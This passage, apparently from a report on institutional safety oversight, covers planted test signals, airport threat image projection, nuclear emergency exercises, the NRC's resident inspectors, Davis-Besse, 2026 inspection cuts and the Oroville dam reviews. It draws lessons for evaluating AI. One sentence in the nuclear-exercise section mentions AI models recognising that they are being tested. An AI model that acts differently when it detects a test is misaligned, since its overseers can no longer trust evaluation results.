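Becker and colleagues think that the probes improved detection itself. The steady false alarm rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the volunteers had only lowered their criterion, the rate would have risen from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, which is less than one extra false alarm per person. An earlier eye-tracking experiment is more persuasive. With probes, volunteers inspected no more items before giving up, but they looked first at items that resembled the probes. The share of targets that volunteers missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent.

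The same mechanism limits the benefit. When volunteers had to look for two different letters but every probe contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. An institution that rehearses only its last disaster may likewise get better at noticing only a repeat of that disaster.

Institutions can also choose searchers who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that five measures together explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. The measures were visual memory, attentional control, vigilance, introversion and skill at finding common targets. Students who did well on them found more rare targets without raising more false alarms. The students searched for letters, though, and the tests might predict performance less well among professionals.

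### False weapons in real luggage

Airports use threat image projection, a system that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener flags the picture, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. Becker and colleagues report that many countries require the system. A screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

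Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, mention a study of screeners at work in which 4 per cent of images contained a false threat. That is still rare, though more common than real guns and bombs. Screeners also look for liquids and other banned items, which helps to offset the rarity of weapons.

If 4 per cent of images contain a false threat, a screener who has examined 1,000 images has seen 40 of them. If she found 28, her detection rate is 70 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. After 10,000 images the margin is under 5 points. Real bombs are too rare to give an airport an estimate this precise.

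It is less clear whether the false threats make screeners better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt such a system early may differ in other ways, and outsiders cannot check because the performance data are secret. The laboratory results also suggest that the system will do little to help screeners find a weapon unlike anything in the image library.

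A false image tests only the person at the screen. In a covert test, somebody tries to carry a banned item through the checkpoint without warning, which also tests the equipment, the procedures and the willingness of staff to stop a passenger. Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners, a figure that goes back to a press account of undercover tests at American airports. It is not comparable with the 30 per cent from the laboratory because it measures how often testers got through, which can happen without anyone overlooking a weapon on a screen. Covert tests take too much time for an airport to score each screener this way every month, and they are better suited to finding gaps in the checkpoint as a whole.

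Planted signals can also show when somebody needs a rest. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that nobody can maintain unbroken attention, however expert or motivated. They report that even highly trained lifeguards become significantly less vigilant within ten minutes of continuous watching. If scores fall late in a shift, a manager can shorten it, which is likely to work better than telling people to concentrate.

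### Rehearsing a reactor accident

American nuclear plants have to rehearse whole emergencies. Federal rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require each site to exercise its emergency plan every two years. State and local authorities must exercise the plans for the surrounding area on the same cycle, though the public need not take part. The operator must send its scenario to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at least 60 days beforehand. The NRC judges the plant's performance and relies on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the state and local authorities.

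To prevent rehearsed performances, the rules require operators to use scenarios that do not let players anticipate the right response, and to vary the content over an eight-year cycle. In that time, a site must rehearse an attack, an accident that starts at or quickly reaches one of the two most serious emergency classes, and an emergency that releases too little radiation, if any, for the public to need protection. Without that last scenario, a crew could do well by always calling for the strongest response.

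The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) tells inspectors to check that each scenario differs reasonably from those of the previous two years. If an operator reuses a whole scenario, inspectors should find out how it keeps the details from the players. The scenario stays out of the public record until the exercise is over. Operators normally may not station players beforehand, and they must document the reason if a complex scenario requires it. Inspectors also check that the events make physical sense, so that a simulated release does not begin before the failure that causes it.

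Nuclear plant crews know roughly when to expect an emergency exercise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes an *Emergency Exercise Schedule*, and inspectors and operators agree on the timetable for the exercise week in advance. The exercise therefore shows what a crew can do when it is ready, and a tired night shift might do worse. Covert tests avoid this problem, which also arises when AI models recognise that they are being tested.

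After each exercise the operator must hold a formal critique and correct every weakness it identifies. If the exercise leaves the Commission without reasonable assurance that responders could protect the public, the operator must hold a remedial exercise. Separate FEMA rules, also on CustomsMobile, require states to show that they have corrected the weaknesses found in their own plans.

Operators still control much of the test. They write the scenario, verify its technical details and hold the critique, while inspectors evaluate the performance. Operators have an interest in scenarios that their staff can pass. Inspectors must check that the events are challenging, but the procedure allows only 10 to 12 hours for the whole review. The rule for sites that store spent nuclear fuel, which FindLaw reproduces, is stricter about the critique. It must come from people who are not directly responsible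 for carrying out the plan.

The requirement has loosened. Plants once had to exercise their plans every year. In December 1992, thirteen years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Virginia Electric Power Company asked for a two-year interval, according to NRC's notice of the change. NRC (1996) staff wrote in a paper on the proposal that the longer interval would give operators greater flexibility in maintaining their capabilities between exercises. The Commission now requires drills between exercises, but instructors may coach the participants and the plant need not activate all its response centres.

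This may have been a reasonable trade, since people can learn a lot from a coached drill. It also halved the number of graded exercises a plant had to hold. The company had to petition the regulator for the change, which left a public record of who had asked for it and why.

### What an exercise should record

An exercise held every two years yields little information if the only record is a pass or a fail, because most of the information lies in what happened during the exercise. A site that has passed ten in a row over twenty years could still have a 26 per cent chance of failing the next one, for the same reason that a clean accident record is limited evidence of safety.

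Observers should record when the players first noticed the trouble, how long they took to classify it and raise the alarm, which steps they got wrong, and whether a controller had to step in. They should also record who knew the scenario beforehand and what coaching the players had, because otherwise later readers cannot tell whether a crew did well through skill or because it had been briefed. They should include false alarms and excessive responses, since a crew can avoid every miss by overreacting to everything.

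A long run of perfect drill scores may mean that the crews are excellent or that the scenarios have become too easy. Organisers can find out which by making the next scenario harder. They will be reluctant if a failure damages careers or the site's reputation. Their superiors can reduce that reluctance by treating a fault found in an exercise as a useful result and punishing only the failure to correct it.

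For each fault, the record should name the person who must correct it, the deadline, and the later test that showed whether the correction worked. American plants must keep records of the scenarios they used over each eight-year cycle, which lets an inspector check that the exercises varied. To check whether the plant is learning from them, the inspector also needs a list of recurring faults.

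## Independent inspectorates

A nuclear plant that writes its own exercise scenario, and knows which week the exercise will take place, controls much of what outsiders see. An inspector with a standing right of entry can arrive on an ordinary day, read the maintenance records and watch a pump test, without an accident or a complaint to justify the visit. That right matters most in a quiet period, when outsiders have few other reasons to look, but having it does not ensure that inspectors use it. Game theorists use a simple model, the inspection game, to study when an inspector will inspect and when an operator will comply.

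### The inspection game

The operator can follow the rules or cut corners, and the inspector can look or stay away. Cutting corners saves the operator *g*, but if the inspector catches it, the operator pays a larger penalty, *F*. Looking costs the inspector *c*, and catching a violation is worth *L* to her, which is larger than *c*. Each cell of the table lists the operator's gain first and the inspector's second.

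| | Inspector looks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Operator complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| Operator cuts corners | g − F, L − c | g, 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the inspector looks and *q* the chance that the operator is cutting corners. An operator who cuts corners always saves *g* but loses *F* if the inspector looks, so he expects to gain *g* − *pF*, which is positive if *g* is greater than *pF*. An inspector who looks always spends *c* but gains *L* if the operator is cutting corners, so the inspector expects to gain from looking only if *qL* is greater than *c*.

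Neither side can settle on one course. If the inspector always looks, the operator complies, and she is spending *c* to find nothing. If she stops looking, the operator cuts corners, and it pays her to look again. The only equilibrium, where neither gains by changing course, leaves both indifferent between their two options:

p = g/F and q = c/L

If cutting corners saves an operator 1 million dollars and the penalty is 10 million, the inspector visits 10 per cent of the time. If a visit costs 50,000 dollars and catching a violation is worth 1 million to the inspector, the operator cuts corners 5 per cent of the time. Raising the penalty to 20 million would not change that 5 per cent, because the inspector would visit half as often.

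If the law instead requires the inspector to look 15 per cent of the time, whatever she expects to find, an operator who cuts corners can expect to lose 1.5 million dollars to save 1 million. He complies, and the inspector finds nothing year after year, so each visit looks like a waste of 50,000 dollars. If her superiors respond by reducing inspections by 38 per cent, the chance of a visit falls to 9.3 per cent and the expected penalty to 930,000 dollars, so cutting corners pays again. If she had started at 20 per cent, the same reduction would have left 12.4 per cent, and the operator would still comply. In either case she would have found nothing before the reduction, so she could not have learned from her findings how much she could safely reduce inspections.

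The model assumes that an inspector who looks always finds the violation. If she finds only half of all violations, she has to look 20 per cent of the time to deter the same operator. The model also assumes that the operator chooses to break the rules, but many dangerous faults come from neglect that nobody chose. A fine does little to deter a manager who does not know that anything is wrong, so inspection helps with these faults only if the inspector notices them.

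### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts its own staff at the plants it regulates. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial of this practice in June 1974 that ran until October 1976. The NRC assigned 20 resident inspectors in 1978 and had them at every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The expansion was already under way when the Three Mile Island accident hastened it in 1979.

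Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC has about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. Workers can bring safety concerns to them directly. Naval Reactors' field offices do similar work, but they report to the head of the program they oversee.

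Resident inspectors work beside the same people every day and may come to see the plant as those people do. The NRC therefore limits their postings to seven years, discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, and requires them to disclose earlier relationships with staff or contractors. They also inspect other sites, which the NRC says makes them more objective.

The Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in 2000, requires a set of baseline inspections at every plant, however good its record. Resident inspectors do some of these, and teams from the regional offices do the rest. Under the NRC's inspection manual, a year's program is complete only if each region has left no more than four procedures undone, and no more than one at any plant. Plants with performance problems get additional inspections. The baseline is close to the legal minimum in the game,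 except that the Commission sets it and can lower it by a vote.

Operators pay for most of this through fees, which relieves taxpayers of that cost but gives the industry a reason to lobby for fewer inspections. Congress still decides how much the agency may spend.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

Resident inspectors were stationed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. The NRC's internal *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, reconstructs what went wrong.

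The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Control rods enter through nozzles in the vessel's steel lid, or head. One nozzle had cracked, and acid from the leaking water had corroded the surrounding steel. On 5 March 2002, workers were withdrawing a machine they had used to repair the nozzle when the nozzle tipped sideways, although some 17 centimetres of steel should have held it in place. They found a cavity of 130 to 190 square centimetres that went right through the steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining had been holding back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, and it was not designed to do so.

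Warning signs had accumulated for years before the 2002 shutdown. Acid from leaks clogged the air coolers in the containment building, and staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. The company blamed a change to some valve piping, but after it reversed the change, staff had to clean the coolers 11 more times before the shutdown. Filters on a radiation monitor, which normally lasted a month, sometimes needed replacing every day. In 1999 they began to collect a reddish-brown powder, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, probably from a small steam leak. Inspections of the reactor head in 1996, 1998 and 2000 all found acid deposits.

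The resident inspectors and their supervisor knew about the leakage, and the supervisor recorded the symptoms in his logbook many times over about three years. He said he usually raised such issues at the regional office's daily meeting. At the start of the 2000 refuelling shutdown, the senior resident learned of deposits on the head but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) reproduces a photograph of rust and acid that a resident inspector was shown during that shutdown.

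The task force concluded that the failure was preventable. It blamed the NRC, the plant and the wider industry for not learning from earlier leaks and cracks at other reactors. It also blamed the plant for giving safety problems too little attention, and the NRC for not connecting the information it had. In 1993 the NRC had accepted the industry's argument that routine checks would reveal a leak before it did serious damage, without verifying some of its key assumptions. Few NRC staff knew of tests suggesting that leaking acid could eat through about 10 centimetres of steel in a year.

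The NRC's graded response also drew attention away from Davis-Besse, because the regional office was concentrating on plants with worse records and NRC managers regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer". In terms of the inspection game, having two inspectors on site every day made a visit almost certain but did much less to raise the chance of catching this fault.

The plant's own safeguards had weakened too. Between 1991 and 2001 its engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. In 2000 the company disbanded an independent safety group that had been set up after a serious equipment failure in 1985, and gave its work to the quality assurance department. That year the department's auditors praised the cleaning of the reactor head without looking at the head or the videotapes of it.

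In late 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at similar reactors, the NRC prepared an order to close Davis-Besse by 31 December. The company offered more information and extra precautions, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February, more than six weeks longer, very probably with most of the cavity already formed.

Davis-Besse shows that the inspectorate needs someone whose job is to connect small warning signs, especially at plants with good records. That one failure cannot show how often resident inspectors catch what a plant has missed. An NRC staff member told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems.

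### The industry's own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. A presidential commission had blamed the accident partly on a belief that the plants were already safe enough. All US nuclear utilities belong to INPO, and its evaluation teams combine INPO staff with people from other utilities, according to slides by Knief (2013), who worked at Three Mile Island for ten years.

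Knief calls this arrangement "communitarian regulation", a term from the political scientist Joseph Rees. Under it, an industry agrees on standards of conduct and its members press one another to meet them. Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against every other company's reactors. Each utility therefore has a selfish reason to care whether the others are careful, even in years without accidents. Insurers also use INPO's ratings.

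INPO also responded to Davis-Besse by convening an advisory group, which wrote principles for a strong safety culture, and by adding safety culture to its plant evaluations in 2005.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. The argument for secrecy is that managers will admit weaknesses to experienced people from other plants if the admission cannot appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Blunt criticism is also easier to give in private. The argument against it is that the companies being evaluated pay for the evaluator, and outsiders cannot check whether its standards have slipped. If every plant came to tolerate the same bad practice, visitors from other plants might not notice it. Researchers also cannot compare INPO's judgements with what later went wrong.

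The two forms of inspection work best together. INPO can press a plant to exceed the legal requirements, while the NRC can publish its findings and order the plant to meet those requirements. In March 2026, Crowell, then one of the NRC's five commissioners, argued in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that INPO's work should complement federal inspection, not replace it.

### Fewer inspections after 25 good years

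The NRC was created in 1975 because critics thought the Atomic Energy Commission was too busy promoting the industry to regulate it properly. Its commissioners serve five-year terms, and both parties long supported its independence. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chair. Kaufman (2025), in *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack*, reports that Annie Caputo, a Republican, announced her resignation the following month. The Senate approved David Wright as a commissioner without a recorded vote in 2020, but this time it confirmed him by 50 votes to 39. According to Nilsen, the White House budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules.

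In the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already asked the NRC to find more efficient ways to inspect plants. An executive order in May 2025 directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed the largest change since the Reactor Oversight Process began. Their *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) would cut required inspection hours by 38 per cent.

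| Area | Hours per site each year, before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Staff based the case for the cuts on more than the absence of accidents. They found that annual precursors had fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 had averaged about half their number in the program's first five years. Findings above the lowest level of safety significance had been about 70 per cent less frequent since 2015 than in the years before. Staff credited better maintenance and changes to the plants themselves. They kept two residents at every site and argued that inspectors could concentrate on the greatest risks.

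This is much better evidence than a clean accident record, and it is reasonable evidence that the plants are safer than they were. It does not show how they would perform with fewer inspections, because every plant received about 2,000 hours of inspection a year or more while the figures improved. The staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many hours they needed.

Staff also looked for procedures that had consistently produced few or no findings. In a video for staff quoted by Nilsen, Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the cuts by saying that the emergency, security and radiation programs were mature and did not "yield a lot of findings". The same inference misleads the inspector in the game, because a procedure that deters violations also produces few findings. The staff noted that inspections can be valuable without findings, but they had no measure of that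 value to compare with the hours saved.

The disadvantages they listed included a possible delay in spotting the early causes of worsening safety and the risk that inspectors would miss hidden faults without large team inspections. They also proposed fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the process that damaged Davis-Besse.

A second change affects what the public can see. Inspectors used to record some problems of very low significance even if they had not yet affected the plant. Under the new rule, they record such a problem only if it has had an actual impact, for example by putting safety equipment out of action. The operator must still correct the problems that go unrecorded. Supporters say the old rule was subjective and inspectors in different regions applied it differently. But the number of published findings will now fall even if plants become no safer, and officials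 could mistake the fall for an improvement. The official who signed for Region III, which oversees Davis-Besse, formally disagreed with the staff paper, and the objection the paper describes concerned this rule.

The Commission approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with several changes, set out in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). It kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which staff had wanted to drop, but made it smaller and less frequent. Staff had also proposed cutting engineering inspections from an average of 280 hours a year to a single annual inspection of 175 hours. The Commission chose one every three years, or about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80 per cent from the 280-hour average. Crowell had voted for the plan but called an annual engineering inspection essential.

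He also disputed the paper's account of the program's history. Staff had compared the current 2,012 hours with 2,165 in 2000, which made the program look almost constant. Crowell pointed out that it had peaked near 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012. The staff's proposal would cut the program almost in half from that peak. He added that investigators of Three Mile Island had blamed the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants at the expense of those already running. The Commission itself described a shift of resources "from oversight to licensing" in its decision. The executive order adds to the pressure to favor licensing. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), it enforces licensing deadlines by limiting the fees the agency can collect.

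The Commission also approved changes to the mock attacks that test plants' guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading these exercises by 2028. Operators will run them while the NRC observes.

Critics see a return to self-policing. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the country no longer had an independent regulator. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the president's orders had essentially broken the agency's independence. Supporters answer that the NRC is finally matching its effort to the risk. At a Senate hearing in May, Ho Nieh, the NRC's current chair, put the savings on oversight at about 9 million dollars and 40 full-time posts (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). The money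 comes to less than 100,000 dollars for each of some 95 reactors. Even the NRC employee who told Nilsen about their worry over missed faults did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

The Commission can restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly, and it plans a self-assessment by December 2028. But inspectors are among the people who would notice a decline, and the staff expected that fewer inspections might delay its discovery. A stronger rule would specify in advance the precursor rate or other measure that would automatically restore the inspection hours. Crowell asked staff to propose indicators of harm by the end of 2026.

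### Capture, expertise and pay

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the interests of those it regulates, can happen through political pressure or habit. Macfarlane's example is Fukushima, where the plant's owner had largely inspected itself. Nilsen notes that Japanese courts later blamed collusion between the company and the government. Davis-Besse shows capture through habit, in which a regulator comes to rely on the industry's calculations without being bribed or threatened.

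Limits on postings and friendships help keep resident inspectors from becoming too close to one plant. Visiting teams have no working relationship with the people they inspect, so the cuts to team inspections also weaken protection against capture. These safeguards help little if commissioners fear dismissal, because commissioners decide what inspectors do.

An inspectorate that loses its experts has to rely on the operator's. Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He said that many who left were senior specialists. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece defending the reforms, cites some more reassuring findings from a report by congressional auditors. The NRC had dismissed only four people, new hires outnumbered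 departures again by the spring, and most of the officials and outsiders the auditors asked were not worried about safety. Even if headcount recovers quickly, new recruits need years to learn what a sign such as a strange colour on a filter might mean.

Pay affects both problems. The NRC recruits some of its resident inspectors from the nuclear industry, and the industry can hire them back. If operators pay much more, the best inspectors leave, and inspectors who hope to follow them have a reason to avoid antagonizing operators. Outside evaluators of AI companies face the same temptation. A ban on moving straight to a regulated company reduces it, but also makes the inspector's job harder to fill. Paying inspectors well is a more direct remedy, and an agency funded by fees can charge the industry for it if Congress allows the spending.

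The NRC tracks whether it can recruit and keep resident inspectors, which should give early warning of a shortage. It also has an inspector general, who investigates the agency itself. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut the inspector general's funds by 24.2 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for the agency as a whole.

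## Periodic safety reviews

In a periodic safety review, the operator must show again, on a fixed date, that the facility is safe enough to run. A regulator who is not satisfied can demand changes or refuse to let it keep running. Most permissions instead continue until somebody objects, so in a quiet period a regulator can keep a facility open by doing nothing. In late 2001, for example, the NRC had to prepare an order before it could close Davis-Besse, and the plant kept running in the meantime.

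Because the law sets the date, regulators also don't have to justify each review. A regulator who orders a special review after thirty years without an accident has to explain why she distrusts a good operator. Scheduled reviews also cover plants with good records, as Davis-Besse had.

Reviewers also ask whether a pump's specification is still good enough, given what engineers have learned since it was written, whereas inspectors mostly check whether the pump meets that specification.

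### The ten-yearly nuclear review

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international nuclear safety standards, recommends a comprehensive review of each nuclear power plant, typically every ten years, in addition to routine inspections. Its *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) sets out a method for these reviews.

The review covers 14 "safety factors". Several concern the plant's design, its present condition, how it is ageing, and whether its equipment would work in the heat and radiation of an accident. Others concern calculations of what could go wrong, including the effects of fires and floods. Reviewers also examine the plant's operating record, lessons from other plants, management and safety culture, procedures, emergency plans, and the radioactivity the plant releases.

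For each factor, the operator compares the plant with current standards and records where it falls short. It ranks the shortfalls by importance to safety, proposes what to fix and when, and must justify any it intends to leave unfixed. If it finds an urgent danger, it must act at once. It also has to consider the shortfalls together, because two weaknesses that are tolerable separately can be dangerous together, as they were on the submarine Thresher. The regulator can then accept the plan, restrict how the plant operates until the work is done, or refuse to let the plant keep operating.

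Comparing a plant with current standards becomes more important as it ages. By August 2024, about a third of the world's operating nuclear plants had run for more than 40 years, and about two-thirds for more than 30, according to the IAEA (2024). A plant of that age can comply with every rule that applied when it opened and still fall well short of the requirements for a new one.

### France and the United States

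France makes this comparison unusually demanding. Its reactor licences have no end date, but the law requires a full review every ten years, after which the regulator sets conditions for further operation. For the latest round, the regulator asked the operator, EDF, to bring its old reactors as close as it reasonably could to the newest French design, the EPR, so a safer new design raises the standard for old reactors too.

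In 2021 the regulator set the conditions on which the 32 oldest reactors could run beyond 40 years. These reactors lack the EPR's chamber for catching and cooling a molten core, so EDF had to fit equipment that would let molten fuel spread across a dry floor and then cover it with water. This is meant to keep the fuel from melting through the concrete base.

This work keeps each reactor out of service for months and occupies engineers who might be more useful elsewhere. EDF can limit the work because it runs many reactors of nearly the same design, so it studies their common problems once before checking each plant. The clearest result is added equipment that the original design did not require. It is much harder to show whether this equipment has made an accident less likely, since these reactors had no core-melt accident before the work either.

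The United States relies on continuous oversight instead of periodic safety reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor for 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time. At renewal, it concentrates on whether the operator can manage the ageing of long-lived parts, such as the reactor vessel and the concrete around it, and does not generally reassess the original design.

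The American argument is that a regulator with inspectors on site should not wait ten years to deal with a problem. The NRC can issue an order or a rule whenever it learns something new, as it did after Three Mile Island, so a full review would repeat much of the work. The NRC must usually show that a new requirement for existing plants would improve safety substantially and justify its cost, unless the change is needed for adequate protection of the public. This rule discourages expensive changes of little value and lets companies plan their investments.

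But the American approach leaves the burden of proof with the regulator. Officials also consider changes one at a time, so perhaps nobody ever asks whether the whole plant is still good enough. The approach depends on strong everyday oversight, which the Commission voted to reduce in March 2026. A country with ten-yearly reviews could make the same cut and still have to re-examine its plants on a set date. The French approach also has a weakness, because the standard stops rising if nobody designs a better reactor.

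### The safety case

Operators of major chemical sites in Europe must also make their safety case again on a schedule. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. AI developers have since borrowed the term.

The operator of a fuel tank near a housing estate might claim that nobody will overfill it and cause an explosion. The argument is that a switch, separate from the ordinary gauge, stops the pump when the fuel gets too high, and the evidence includes test records for the switch. An outsider can then challenge a specific part of this reasoning, for example by asking whether one power failure would disable both the gauge and the switch.

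The European Union's rules for such sites are named after Seveso, the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. Under the current directive, adopted in 2012, sites holding the largest quantities of dangerous substances must submit a safety report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. In it, the operator must show that it has identified how a major accident could happen and taken the necessary measures to prevent one. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new knowledge justifies it. The authorities must prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient, and may prohibit it if the operator fails to submit the report.

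The operator must review the safety report every five years but only has to update it where necessary. If nothing has gone wrong at the fuel tank, the easiest way to complete the review is to change only the date on the cover. In a useful review, the operator would check whether anybody has tested the switch recently, whether the tank now holds a more volatile fuel, and whether the housing estate has grown. The five-year schedule does not ensure that anybody makes these checks.

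### Oroville

Oroville Dam in northern California, the tallest in the United States, has two spillways for releasing floodwater. The main one is a concrete chute with gates at the top, and the emergency one is a weir from which water runs down an unprotected hillside. The California Department of Water Resources owns the dam, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses its hydroelectric project. Since 1965 federal rules have required owners of such dams to have outside consultants inspect them every five years, in addition to the regulators' inspections.

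On 7 February 2017, while the main spillway was releasing water, part of the chute's concrete floor lifted away and the water eroded the rock underneath. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage. Over the following days they limited the flow down the chute, partly to keep debris and high water in the river from flooding the power plant. The lake then overflowed the emergency weir for the first time. The water was only half a metre deep there, but it rapidly eroded the hillside back towards the weir, and officials ordered nearly 188,000 people to leave.

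FERC required the department to appoint outside investigators, and the Independent Forensic Team (2018) traced the failure to the 1960s. Drains under the chute stuck up into the concrete, so a slab meant to be 38 centimetres thick was less than half that above them. Cracks soon appeared along the drains. Where the slab later failed, builders had laid it on weathered rock and clay, although the specification required them to dig down to sound rock. They had set the steel anchors meant to hold the slab down in the same soft material.

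During the first large release of water, in 1969, state inspectors called the amount of water coming out of the drains "mystifying". Later inspectors repeatedly reported the cracks and flows but showed little concern. As with the shuttle's O-rings, people came to treat a warning as normal behaviour. The department repaired the chute five times between 1977 and 2013. It classed the last two repairs as routine maintenance and did not submit them to the regulators for approval.

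The consultants' five-yearly reports all concluded that the Oroville project was suitable for continued operation, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *FERC Inspection Reports*. A panel convened by FERC found that eight of the reports, over nearly 45 years, had left significant safety issues unaddressed (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes*). Some consultants had merely updated earlier information. They described the rock under the spillway chute as competent or excellent, although a map made during construction showed a wide, deep band of weathered rock just where the chute later broke.

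The Independent Forensic Team reached a similar conclusion. The reviews concentrated on changes since the previous review, and some descriptions had been copied from report to report by "cut and paste". The team found no record that anyone had ever reviewed the chute's design, construction and performance in detail.

### How a mistake becomes a fact

The history of the emergency spillway shows how copying can turn a mistake into an accepted fact. Before construction, geologists drilled the site and found very weathered rock tens of feet down. A 1962 report warned that such rock would erode and needed protection where erosion mattered. The final geological report left out the detailed drilling logs, and its opening description of the rock emphasized how hard and dense it was when fresh.

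When outside groups questioned the spillway during the dam's relicensing, the department replied in a 2005 memorandum that the spillway stood on "bedrock that will not erode". The attached drilling logs came from the weir, not the hillside below it, and even they showed deep weathering. FERC received the memorandum and, as far as the investigators know, did not notice the contradiction. A 2009 department study relied on the memorandum and assumed about a metre of loose material on the hillside, although its own table listed weathered material down to 11 metres.

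In 2014 a team listed the ways Oroville Dam could fail, in an exercise called a potential failure mode analysis. The team essentially described what would happen to both spillways three years later. It set the chute failure aside because it believed that the rock would resist erosion and that the failure would not release the lake. It may have been right about the lake, but 188,000 people still had to leave their homes. The team included no specialist in spillway design. The five-yearly report issued that year contained drawings of the slab, but investigators found no evidence that anybody had studied them.

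Suppose that a careful reviewer who starts from the original records has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the soft rock. If eight such reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is about 6 per cent. If seven of them instead copy the first reviewer's findings, the chance is 70 per cent.

During the emergency, the department's geologists and engineers read the old records. Within days they had recognised the poor rock and were arguing strongly against letting the lake spill over the weir. Executives, worried about losing the power plant, went ahead with a plan that made a spill likely. The records were available and staff could understand them, but the five-yearly reviews had not required anyone to read them.

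The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Hendron and colleagues point out that the chute ran only about ten times in 51 years and that its surface gave no obvious sign of imminent failure. The two groups of investigators also disagree about the mechanism. The forensic team thinks water forced through cracks and joints lifted the slab. The FERC panel thinks it at least as plausible that water had slowly washed soil from beneath the slab until it sank slightly, leaving a ledge that caught the current. Both groups agree, however, that the foundation was poor, and the original records showed it.

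The reviews may even have done some harm, because the department relied on them and did too little to look for problems itself. Reputable consultants and two regulators had examined its dam for half a century, at considerable expense, and the department reasonably took comfort from the results. But the rules were vague about how thorough the consultants should be, and owners did not always pay for a comprehensive review.

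### The new federal rule

FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022) rewrote requirements that had hardly changed since 1981. Outside consultants still visit every five years, but every second visit must now be a comprehensive assessment. The team must examine drawings of the dam as built and the assumptions and calculations used to judge its safety. It must also compare the original design and construction with current best practice, and do new calculations where needed. If the team cannot check an old analysis or disagrees with it, it must recommend a new one.

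The rule also limits copying from earlier reports. Consultants can no longer refer to an earlier report and describe only what has changed. When some in the industry asked whether consultants could simply state that they agreed with earlier analyses, FERC answered that they must explain why. If consultants on the same team disagree, the report must describe the dissent.

FERC must approve the team in advance and can turn down a consultant whose recent reports it has rejected. Consultants may not evaluate their own earlier work. Commenters worried that too few qualified engineers were available, and FERC replied that larger teams would let younger engineers gain experience. But the owner still proposes the team, so consultants who hope to be hired again have a reason not to be too difficult. For one new risk analysis at Oroville, Congress reduced the owner's influence by having a professional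 body, the United States Society on Dams, nominate the consultants (California Department of Water Resources, 2021).

FERC has less power to refuse continued operation than a nuclear regulator has. It can reject a poor report, but a hydroelectric licence does not lapse when a report falls due. A dam also cannot be shut down like a reactor, because the water is still behind it. The practical equivalent for a dam whose safety is in doubt is an order to keep the reservoir low, which means the owner loses water and electricity.

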